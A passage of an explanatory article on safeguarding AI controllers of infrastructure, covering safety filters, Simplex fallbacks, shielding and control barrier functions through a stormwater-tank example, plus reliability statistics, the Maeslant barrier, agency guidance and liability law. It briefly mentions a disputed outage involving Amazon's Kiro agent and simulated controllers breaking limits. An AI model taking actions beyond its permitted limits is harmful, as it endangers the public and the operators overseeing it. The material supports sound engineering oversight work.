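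The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that AI is safe to put in charge. Companies rarely publish reports as detailed as AWS's, and the Kiro dispute shows how hard it can be to establish an agent's part in a failure. Most grid operators still keep AI in an advisory role, so it has had few opportunities to cause a blackout by itself.

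## Limits, safety filters and fallback controllers

An operator can use a learned controller without ruling out every failure if a simpler, verified part of the system can always keep the plant safe. *S3A* (2012), a design for protecting control systems against intruders, calls this "using simplicity to control complexity" and notes that engineers have applied the idea to pacemakers and aircraft electronics. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than everything that might happen before it.

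For an AI-controlled pumping station, engineers would have to prove that the simple fallback controller takes over soon enough and works when it does, but not that every decision by the AI is good. Bad decisions within the limits could still waste money.

### Six layers of protection

Suppose a learned controller runs the pump that empties a stormwater tank. Every 300 seconds it chooses how much water to pump out, and it tries to save electricity. The water must not rise above 5.0 metres. Six layers can protect the tank:

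1. Fixed action limits reject impossible or damaging commands, such as an outflow above the pump's maximum.
2. Rate limits cap how far the outflow may change from one decision to the next, because sudden changes can send pressure surges through the pipes.
3. A safety filter predicts the effect of each command on the water level and alters any command that could take it above 5.0 metres.
4. A fallback controller takes over if the learned controller fails or leaves its permitted range. Here it could be a rule that runs the pump at full power above a set level.
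5. Independent physical protection works without the software. A float switch can start the pump directly, and an overflow channel can carry water away if the pump fails.
6. Manual operation lets staff run the pump themselves.

Action and rate limits are easy to guarantee because they depend only on the commands. But a command of zero outflow satisfies both limits even when the tank is full, so the tank also needs a filter that accounts for the water level.

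### How early the filter must act

The tank has an area of 100 square metres and the water level is 4.0 metres. Rain can add up to 0.20 cubic metres a second, or 60 cubic metres in a 300-second step, which raises the level by 0.6 metres. With the pump off, the water can reach 4.6 metres after one step and 5.2 metres after two.

If L is the current level and q is the outflow, the highest possible level after one step is

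L + 3 × (0.20 − q),

where 3 is the 300 seconds divided by the area. At 4.6 metres, the filter must keep this at or below 5.0, so it must require an outflow of at least 0.067 cubic metres a second. If the learned controller proposes 0.03, the filter raises it to 0.067. If the controller proposes 0.15, the filter leaves it alone.

This works only if the pump responds at once. Suppose the pump needs one full step to start. At 4.0 metres, a filter that looks one step ahead predicts at most 4.6 metres and leaves the pump off. At 4.6 metres it switches the pump on, but the water can reach 5.2 metres before the pump moves any of it. The tank can therefore overflow even when the filter applies its rule correctly at every step.

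A filter for this pump has to predict the water level two steps ahead, so it must start the pump whenever the level is above 3.8 metres. If the pump started instantly, the filter could wait until 4.4 metres. The slow start therefore leaves the learned controller with 60 cubic metres less storage for delaying pumping until electricity is cheap. Staff could not correct the problem if the filter acted too late, because the water can rise from 4.6 metres to the limit in 200 seconds.

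### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has three parts: an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified, a fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. Engineers certify the fallback and the decision module in advance, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains. The decision module accepts a command only if the fallback will still be able to keep the plant safe afterward.

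With the slow pump, the fallback can keep the water within the tank's limit if it takes over at any level up to 4.4 metres, because the water rises by at most 0.6 metres while the pump starts. The decision module therefore lets the advanced controller leave the pump off for another step only if the level will be at or below 4.4 metres when that step ends.

A weak fallback restricts the advanced controller. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that the advanced controller can operate only within the region where engineers have certified the fallback. Their design for mobile robots switches between several fallbacks to enlarge that region.

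A fallback may also be too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

### Shielding

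A shield blocks any action that could lead to a breach of formal rules, including rules about the order of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) writes these rules in temporal logic, a language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen. For example, a rule might forbid a pump from restarting within 10 minutes of stopping, to protect its motor.

The software that builds the shield works backwards from the states that break a rule. It marks those states, then every state from which the controller might be unable to avoid a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. For example, it blocks stopping the pump at 4.0 metres. Stopping would break no rule in the first step, but the restart rule would keep the pump off for two steps, and by then the water could be at 5.2 metres.

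A shield needs no information about how the learned controller works, so it can also protect the plant while the controller is still learning. But it needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states, and such models grow quickly as equipment is added. If software divides a tank's level into 50 bands and the pump can be off, starting or running, there are 150 states. Ten such tanks and pumps have more than 10²¹ combined states. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes shielding as a widely studied theoretical approach, and reports only one known tool available for building shields in environments involving chance.

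### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function measures how far the plant is from its limit. For the tank it can be b = 5.0 − L, the remaining height in metres. The filter enforces the condition

rate of change of b ≥ −α × b,

where α is a positive number that engineers choose. The water may rise quickly while the tank is fairly empty, must slow down as it nears the limit, and may not rise at all once it gets there. Among the outflows that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's proposal.

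For the tank, the condition becomes

(0.20 − q) / 100 ≤ α × (5.0 − L).

With α at 1/300 per second and the water at 4.6 metres, the condition requires an outflow of at least 0.067, the same as the one-step test. Halving α raises the requirement to 0.133, so the filter acts earlier and more gently. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states that a plant that starts within its limits is guaranteed to stay within them if the condition holds at every instant. A controller that decides every five minutes therefore needs a version of the condition that covers whole steps.

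### What the guarantees assume

Each of these methods depends on assumptions about the plant. Suppose the level sensor reads 4.6 metres and the filter requires an outflow of 0.067 from a pump that responds at once. The table shows how high the water could be five minutes later if one assumption is false.

| Assumption | How it fails | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate | A fifth of the tank is closed for cleaning, which leaves 80 square metres | 5.10 m |
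| Disturbances stay within bounds | A storm brings 0.22 cubic metres a second | 5.06 m |
| The sensor works | It reads 0.2 metres too low | 5.20 m |
| The pump is strong enough | Wear has cut its maximum to 0.05 cubic metres a second | 5.05 m |

Small errors usually weaken the guarantee but don't remove it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a plant can still stay within looser limits despite disturbances. In the second row, the tank would stay below 5.06 metres as long as the inflow didn't exceed 0.22. Engineers can therefore set the filter's limit at 4.9 metres, which leaves the last 10 centimetres for errors but reduces usable storage.

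An underpowered actuator is harder to compensate for with a margin. If the pump could remove only 0.15 cubic metres a second, the level would keep rising by 0.15 metres a step in the heaviest rain, even if the filter ran the pump at full power. The pump would have to start when the level reached 1.4 metres to get through a two-hour storm.

One safeguard can also stop another from working. With the pump off at 4.6 metres, the filter needs to raise the outflow by 0.067, but a rate limit might allow a rise of only 0.05 at a time. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examines conflicts of this kind, in which no command satisfies both the safety condition and the equipment's limits. For some simple systems, it gives a way to calculate in advance where a permitted command exists.

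The protective software must also keep running. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the Simplex guarantee holds only if the fallback and the decision module run in every control cycle, so if they share a computer with the advanced controller, a crash can remove all the protection. Some designs therefore put the fallback and decision module on a separate chip. Engineers also have to examine shared sensors, power supplies and communications, according to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026). If the tank's only level sensor sticks at 3.0 metres, the learned controller, the filter and the fallback will all leave the pump off, but a float switch with its own wiring would still start it.

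### Simulations with and without a filter

Three recent studies measured the effect of adding a safety filter. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) trained agents on a small simulated grid and then forced a line out of service. The filter simulated each action one step ahead. If it predicted that a line would exceed 98% of its limit, it replaced the action with doing nothing.

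*STEMS* (2025) simulated a year of hourly decisions for eight Texas buildings with batteries and solar panels. Its safety filter used control barrier functions to enforce limits on the batteries, the buildings' power use and the grid.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) simulates a month of heating in one bedroom of a real Swiss apartment. A safety filter limits the heating so that the building meets its commitment to the grid operator, which can ask it to use, say, 30% less energy than usual during certain hours. The filter bases the power limit on how much of the energy allowance is left. If 6 kWh remain for six hours, the heating can average 1 kW, and the filter lets it exceed that by a margin that shrinks towards the end of the period.

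| Study | Without the filter | With the filter | Performance given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik | The grid survived 50 of 200 steps, and lines peaked at 121% of their limit | 158 steps, 114% | Not reported as a cost |
| *STEMS* | 20.8% of steps broke a limit | 5.6% | Cost rose by 1.3% |
| Jüni and colleagues | The controller missed some requests | It met every request | Cost rose by 7.5% and discomfort by 3% |

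In *STEMS*, the filter removed nearly three-quarters of the violations at very little cost. The paper claims mathematical guarantees of safety, but the filtered controller still broke limits for 5.6% of the year, or about 490 hours. When no action satisfies every limit, the software resorts to emergency actions. During simulated power cuts, 8–11% of steps broke a limit, which the paper attributes to batteries running short in long outages. The baseline, ordinary rule-based control, broke limits in 35% of steps over the normal year.

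Malik's filter tripled the time the grid survived, but lines still peaked at 14% above their limit on average. When the filter overruled the agent, it could only do nothing, which helps little once the loss of one line has overloaded others. A different agent, which set broad goals before choosing actions, survived every step. The filter overruled that agent about once every four runs, compared with 24 times per run for the plain agent, so most of the gain came from the better controller. On a larger grid, the plain agent survived every step without a filter. The preprint has a single author and still contains placeholder text for its figures, so the results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

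Jüni and colleagues do not count the requests that the unfiltered controller missed. They say in their abstract that the filter also improved energy use and cost, but in their one-month results both were slightly higher with the filter. The room was also less comfortable with the filter, which protected only the energy allowance. Even so, the bill with the filter was less than half the bill under simple thermostat rules.

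None of these comparisons took place on physical equipment. Ullah and colleagues report that correcting a data-centre controller's actions cut temperature violations far more than penalising violations during training did. The DCVerse project obtained its energy saving in a digital twin, not in the data centre. In that project, Zhang and colleagues move unsafe actions to the nearest safe ones and keep conservative strategies in reserve, but they tested no version without the correction. BCOOLER ran real cooling plants with a filter based on its constraint predictions, but its trials compared it with the rules already installed, not with an unfiltered version.

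### Limits that nobody knows or that change

A filter can enforce only the limits people give it. If a line rating is too high for a hot day, the filter will allow unsafe loads, just as an optimiser would. Safe limits can also change slowly. New houses below a reservoir reduce the flow that operators can safely release, but the filter will keep using the old figure until someone updates it. A utility could give each limit an expiry date, after which the filter uses a more cautious value until staff measure the limit again.

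A limit in the wrong place can also make the filter interfere too often. Jäger and colleagues note that safety filters can cause chattering, or rapid switching back and forth. At the tank, the filter might repeatedly start the pump at 4.4 metres, only for the learned controller to stop it five minutes later. Letting the fallback keep control until the water has dropped to 3.0 metres would prevent this, but the learned controller would then be in charge less often. Frequent interventions suggest that either the controller or the limit is wrong.

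### Systems that cannot stop

Safety filters work best when the system has a safe state it can return to. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested filters on simulated vehicles, which are safe when stopped. One filter approved an action only if the vehicle could still stop safely afterwards, and it allowed no violations. Another used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It reduced violations considerably but could not guarantee that none would occur. Calculating the safe states exactly was impossible because that method fails beyond about six continuous variables, and the vehicles had more than 40.

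A power grid has thousands of variables, and operators cannot make it safe by switching it off, because an outage is what they are trying to prevent. Disconnecting an overloaded line to protect it raises the same problem, because the line's power shifts onto other lines.

The fallback for a grid therefore has to be another working controller, such as a conventional optimiser that solves a cautious dispatch every few minutes. If demand rises by 20 MW a minute, the optimiser's last plan is 200 MW short after ten minutes, and reserve plants have to make up the difference. The learned controller must also stay within the range that the fallback can handle. If the optimiser can recover from a line failure only when lines are loaded below 80% of capacity, the learned controller cannot safely load them to 95%, which removes much of the reason for using it.

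### Fallbacks that decay from disuse

A fallback that works on the day of installation may not work five years later. Official guidance calls for operators to have failsafes, but idle equipment can develop faults that go unnoticed. Suppose the safety proof for a learned controller relies on a standby pump working, and the pump has a 2% chance each month of developing a hidden fault. If staff run the pump every month and repair any fault they find, it has about a 1% chance of being broken when they need it. If they run it once a year, the chance is about 11%.

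Fallback software and operators' skills also deteriorate. Rules that engineers tuned for two old chillers may work badly for their replacements, and nobody will notice while the learned controller is running the plant. Operators who seldom run a plant by hand lose the ability to diagnose it. Regular use of the fallback is the best protection against all three problems. BCOOLER's trials provided this incidentally, because the installed rules ran the plant every other day. A permanent system could hand control to its fallback for one ordinary day a month, when a fault would waste some energy but staff would have time to repair it.

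## Testing, reliability targets and law

Each monthly test that a fallback passes adds to a record of successes, as does each week without incident under a learned controller. The length of such a record mainly determines how much it shows about rare, serious events.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose serious events happen independently at each site, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in T site-years is e^(−λT), where a site-year is one year of operation at one site. Statisticians commonly reject any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives this test satisfies

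e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

Under the rule of three, if no failures have occurred, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the amount of operating experience. The rule also works for separate occasions. If a gate has closed n times without failing, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing each time is about 3/n.

To show fewer than one serious event in ten years, an operator therefore needs 30 site-years without one. With two failure-free three-month trials, or half a site-year, the operator can show only that the rate is below about six events a year. BCOOLER controlled its two cooling plants for a total of about a quarter of a site-year, so even if nothing serious went wrong, the bound would be 12 events a year.

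A high bound means that the evidence is thin, not that the controller is dangerous. A good controller can also fail the test. One that causes a serious event every 20 years has only a 22% chance of completing 30 site-years without one, and one that causes an event every century has a 74% chance. If a single event occurs, the operator needs about 47 site-years instead of 30 to show the same rate.

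The same arithmetic applies to people. If a plant's staff have run it for 15 years without a serious event, their record shows only that such events happen less often than about once every five years.

### Pooling sites and updating software

Thirty sites could supply 30 site-years of data in one year. Pooling their data is valid only if the sites run the same software on similar equipment with the same protective layers, their staff define a serious event in the same way, and their failures are independent.

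A group of sites can meet a reliability target on average even if a few of them miss it badly. Suppose 27 sites each have one serious event every 50 years, while three sites with old pumps each have four every five years. The group's total is 27 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.94 events a year, or just under 0.1 per site. That meets a target of one event per site every ten years, but each site with old pumps has one about every 15 months. The owner of another plant with old pumps should look at the record of those three sites rather than the group average.

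Sites in one region also share weather. If the controller fails only in the kind of heatwave that comes once a decade, a mild year at 30 sites provides no evidence about it. If a shared cause would make every site fail together, a year at all 30 sites counts as only one year of testing for it, which bounds the rate of such failures at about three a year. Adding sites in other climates helps test for failures caused by weather, but not for a bug that appears everywhere on the same date.

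Software updates weaken past evidence because, strictly, a record applies only to the version that produced it. If a new version is released every month, 30 sites collect 2.5 site-years of data on each version, which bounds the rate at 1.2 events per site per year. BCOOLER retrained its networks daily, so each version ran for about a day. Updates can also introduce faults. If one update in 100 leads to a serious event at a site, monthly updates cause 0.12 events a year there, which alone exceeds a target of 0.1.

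Engineers can still use some of the old evidence. If a safety filter's code and limits stay the same while the model it supervises changes, the filter's record remains relevant unless the new model creates conditions outside that record. They can also test the new version on past faults and near misses, then release it at a few sites before the rest.

Test evidence can go out of date even if the software doesn't change. CISA and its partners warn that distribution shift, such as a change in a plant's processes, can make a model less accurate over time.

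### From past data to live control

A new controller can go through several stages before it runs a whole plant:

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Whether forecasts match events and proposals respect the limits | How the plant would respond to settings that nobody tried |
| Simulation | How the controller handles storms, breakdowns and false readings that engineers create | Problems that the simulation leaves out |
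| Shadow operation, in which software makes proposals that nobody carries out | Whether live data arrive on time and how often the software disagrees with staff | What its proposals would have caused |
| Limited control, such as one pump within a narrow range | How the real equipment responds | Rare events and behaviour outside that range |
| Wider control | Performance across seasons and sites | The rate of very rare failures, unless experience is very long |

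Simulation is the only stage of testing that can supply thousands of emergencies. If a controller gets through 30,000 independent simulated storms without flooding a tank, the rule of three puts its chance of failing in such a storm at no more than one in 10,000, with 95% confidence. That bound applies to the simulated tank, and it could be worthless for the real one if the real pump takes five minutes to start and the simulated pump starts at once.

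In shadow operation, a controller reads real sensors and proposes actions but can't carry them out, so it can't do harm. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 proposals a day. If it disagrees with the staff on 5% of them, experts have about 14 cases a day to examine. But small errors that would gradually empty a tank might look harmless, because the staff keep refilling it.

CISA and its partners recommend first testing AI software on equipment set up for that purpose, where simple tests let engineers make changes quickly. Later tests should use more realistic systems, including hardware in the loop, in which real control equipment is connected to a simulated plant. Operators should use the software in a live plant only after enough of this testing, and should continue testing it there. They should also set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI.

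The US government's Idaho National Laboratory is one of very few places where engineers can damage a real power system on purpose. It has a full-size transmission loop that it can isolate from the public grid. In a 2007 test of a possible cyber-attack, its engineers wrecked a diesel generator by repeatedly opening and closing its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. Similar tests could show what a learned controller's worst commands would do to real machinery. A single loop cannot reproduce the interactions of a regional grid, so developers would still need large simulations.

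### Safety integrity levels

Engineers can already set reliability targets for protective equipment using IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that acts only occasionally, such as a float switch that starts a pump, the level depends on the equipment's chance of failing when needed.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed must be below | Failure-free uses needed to show this |
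|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

The last column is calculated using the rule of three and is not part of the standard. For equipment that works continuously, the standard instead limits the rate of dangerous failures. At SIL 1, the limit is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years.

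A separate protective layer can greatly reduce the trial time a learned controller needs. Suppose two short trials show only that the controller causes a dangerous situation at most six times a year. If an independent float switch meets SIL 2, it fails in fewer than one of every 100 such situations. The rate of serious events is then below 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 a year, or one in about 17 years. That meets the ten-year target with half a site-year of trials instead of 30 site-years. The calculation fails if the controller can also disable the switch, or if the switch was not designed to stop that danger.

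Hardly any equipment gets 30,000 tests, so engineers usually calculate its reliability from the failure rates of its parts and how often staff inspect them. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, so the standard relies on a strict development process with written requirements and repeated checks. Learned controllers fit this process badly because nobody writes their decision rules. The standard's 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. CISA and its partners warn that AI may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that most international technical standards for AI focus on office computing.

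### The Maeslant storm barrier

In the 1990s, the Netherlands gave a computer authority over a major safety decision, when to close the Maeslant barrier. The barrier's two floating gates, each about 210 metres long, can close the shipping channel between Rotterdam and the North Sea. The computer system, called BOS, combines weather and water-level forecasts and closes the barrier if it predicts that the water at Rotterdam will rise more than 3 metres above the Dutch reference level. BOS is conventional software that follows fixed rules, not a learned controller.

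Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency that runs the barrier, wanted it to fail in no more than one closure in 1,000. Its engineers judged that people could not meet that target. They expected a storm to require closure only about once in ten years, so a crew would have little experience of closing the barrier in a real storm. The crew would also be under great stress. Closing the barrier keeps ships out of one of the world's busiest ports, which could tempt people to wait too long.

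The automated barrier didn't meet the target either. In the mid-2000s, a reassessment put its chance of failing to close at about one in ten. The estimate covered the whole barrier, including its machinery, software and maintenance, not just BOS's decisions. Rijkswaterstaat improved the equipment and software, tightened maintenance and prepared crews to step in when something failed. This brought the estimate down to about one in 100, which became the new requirement.

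If a storm requires closure once in ten years, these figures have very different consequences:

| Chance of failure per closure | Average time between failed closures in a storm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 10 | 100 years |

A failed closure would not necessarily flood Rotterdam, because the city also has dikes.

Experience alone could never have confirmed the original target of one failure in 1,000 closures. The barrier opened in 1997, and Rijkswaterstaat closes it for a test about once a year. Thirty closures without a failure would show only that it fails less than about one time in ten, and most closures so far took place in calm weather. Confirming the target would take 3,000 annual tests without a failure. December 2023 was the first time BOS closed the barrier because a storm crossed the normal threshold, a useful success that barely changes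 the estimate.

The designers had good reason to doubt people, but they greatly overestimated the reliability of the machine they chose instead. People then became part of the solution, because crews who can repair a fault or operate the gates by hand protect against failures that BOS cannot correct. The case supports automating a rare decision when a clear rule exists and human delay is dangerous. It also shows why operators should keep checking the reliability of the whole system after it opens.

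### Guidance from nine agencies

Nine agencies wrote the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology: CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI from the United States, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. By "safety" they mean preventing physical harm to people or property. Their conclusion would allow a language model to summarise maintenance records, but not to decide whether to override a high-water alarm.

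For AI more broadly, they advise operators to limit active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the software's responses. The word "limit" still allows a controller to adjust cooling setpoints within a narrow range, especially if it returns control to ordinary automation when something goes wrong. NSA (2025) summarises the advice as keeping people involved in critical decisions and using AI only when its benefits clearly outweigh its risks.

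Other parts of the guidance deal with ordinary engineering and purchasing:

- Operators should ask whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI.
- Plants should send data out to an AI system instead of giving it permanent access to the control network.
- Contracts should require vendors to disclose AI features and let the operator switch them off.
- Logs should record the AI's decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines.

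The last of these would help investigators after an incident such as the disputed outage involving Amazon's Kiro.

The guidance states that it imposes no requirements and does not override existing law. It sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of site-years, so two operators could both claim to follow it after very different amounts of testing.

### Safety components under the EU AI Act

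The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets binding requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not mention sewers or waste collection.

What counts as a safety component isn't always clear. The Act defines it as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. For infrastructure, an explanatory passage narrows this to systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's safety but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure.

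An AI system that watches for dangerous pressure in a water main would therefore probably count. A learned controller that schedules pumps to save electricity is harder to classify. It fits the definition because its failure could leave a district without water, but it doesn't fit the explanation well because its job is to run the network. Regulators could end up applying stricter rules to a pressure alarm than to the controller whose mistakes trigger it.

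Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical records and build in logging. The system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, but the Act sets no numerical failure rate. People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system, but they don't have to approve every action, so closed-loop control remains possible. Developers of infrastructure systems generally assess their own compliance, without an outside check before the system goes on sale.

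The developer must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to the authorities within two days of learning of it. Breaching the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and the other listed uses, the National Law Review reports. Systems already on the market by the deadline generally do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. This could encourage some operators to install systems early and then avoid major updates, even ones that would improve safety.

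### Grid standards in North America

NERC's reliability standards for the grid need FERC's approval in the United States. Congress made them enforceable there in 2005, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. Penalties for US companies can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

The standards neither ban AI from control rooms nor require a special licence for it. According to FERC, the cybersecurity standards, known as the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, set the results that companies must achieve and let them choose the technology. A grid operator that used AI would have to keep the grid within the same limits as any other. Another standard requires grid operators to staff their real-time control desks with NERC-certified people, so an operator cannot simply replace its dispatchers with software.

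Soo Jin Kim, NERC's vice-president for engineering and standards, says that the grid is changing faster than NERC's security standards, according to the American Public Power Association. NERC published a plan for updating them in January 2026. In *CIP Roadmap*, Georgoulis explains that one concern is the grid's growing reliance on systems that the standards class as low-impact, including some of the electronics that connect solar farms and batteries. That label could be misleading if many such sites shared a faulty controller.

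Two changes could make AI easier to adopt. In March 2026, FERC approved 11 revised standards that allow companies to use virtualisation, which lets one physical computer run as several separate ones (FERC, 2026). NERC is also exploring a parallel set of standards better suited to cloud computing and outside suppliers, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). Many AI models run on a vendor's computers, so these rules could affect where a utility may use them.

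The most urgent new rules treat AI as a source of electricity demand. On 16 July 2026, six days before the mass disconnection of data centres in Virginia, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and similar customers by the end of the year. POWER Magazine reports that the standards could make data-centre companies directly accountable for the first time. NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). These proposals cover data centres' effects on the grid but not AI that helps run it.

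The power industry is developing its own tests for AI in grid operations. EPRI has started SAFERai.power, an initiative to produce a list of risks and failure modes, templates for documenting evidence and an open-source assessment tool. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC, PJM, MISO, Microsoft and many utilities among more than 25 founding members. A common template could make it easier to pool experience across utilities. But many of the members sell or use the systems they will be assessing, so regulators would still need independent checks.

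### New York's audit

Regulators cannot judge how well utilities control AI until they know where utilities use it. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the utilities must also submit their policies and procedures, which the Commission will compare with accepted frameworks for governing AI. They must then submit further reports twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

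The Commission defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This definition covers a customer-service chatbot and a program that forecasts power cuts, and it might cover some conventional optimisers. Most of the known uses in New York give AI little authority. Con Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service and inspections, and the New York Power Authority uses it to study drone data on trees near power lines.

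The order does not restrict any of these uses. The Commission plans to use the reports to decide what further regulation it needs. It cannot tell from a list of systems how often they fail, so the later reports would be more useful if they also stated how much authority each system has, how many months it has run, its software version and its serious errors. The Commission could then apply the rule of three across the state.

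Connecticut may open a similar inquiry. Its attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator for one in October 2026, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). In their petition, they ask for details of each AI system and how closely people supervise it.

### Who is liable when an automated decision causes harm

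Software is not a legal person, so liability falls on the people and organisations that make or use it. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount. In a small case in 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

People injured by infrastructure usually bring their claims against the operator first. In many countries, they have to show that the operator failed to take reasonable care. A court could ask whether the operator tested the controller, kept a working fallback and acted on earlier warnings. Although the nine-agency guidance is voluntary, it may matter because a claimant can cite it as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

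In the EU, injured people may also have a claim against the developer. A new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or its link to the harm. The directive also covers defects from updates that the developer controls, and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale.

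The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not a factory's lost income during a blackout. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on civil liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims based on an operator's carelessness therefore still depend mainly on each country's law.

US law varies by state and often protects utilities. Regulators commonly approve terms of service under which a utility has to pay for an outage only if it was grossly negligent. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT, which ordered the power cuts of February 2021, has sovereign immunity and so is protected from most lawsuits. Penalties under NERC's standards fall on the company registered as responsible for the relevant part of the grid, not on the vendor of its software.

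The contract between an operator and a vendor usually determines how they share the cost of an accident. Suppose a controller causes a $5 million accident, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to its annual fee of $200,000. The operator or its insurer would pay the other $4.8 million. The vendor would have little financial reason to prevent rare accidents, even though it may understand the software best. An operator could ask for a higher limit, or require the vendor to supply logs and test results that would help establish the cause.

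Human approval can also blur responsibility. If an employee has to approve more proposals than anyone could check and one of them causes an accident, the employee will still be on record as having approved it. Blaming the employee would be unfair. The company chose the software and the staffing, so it should bear the cost.
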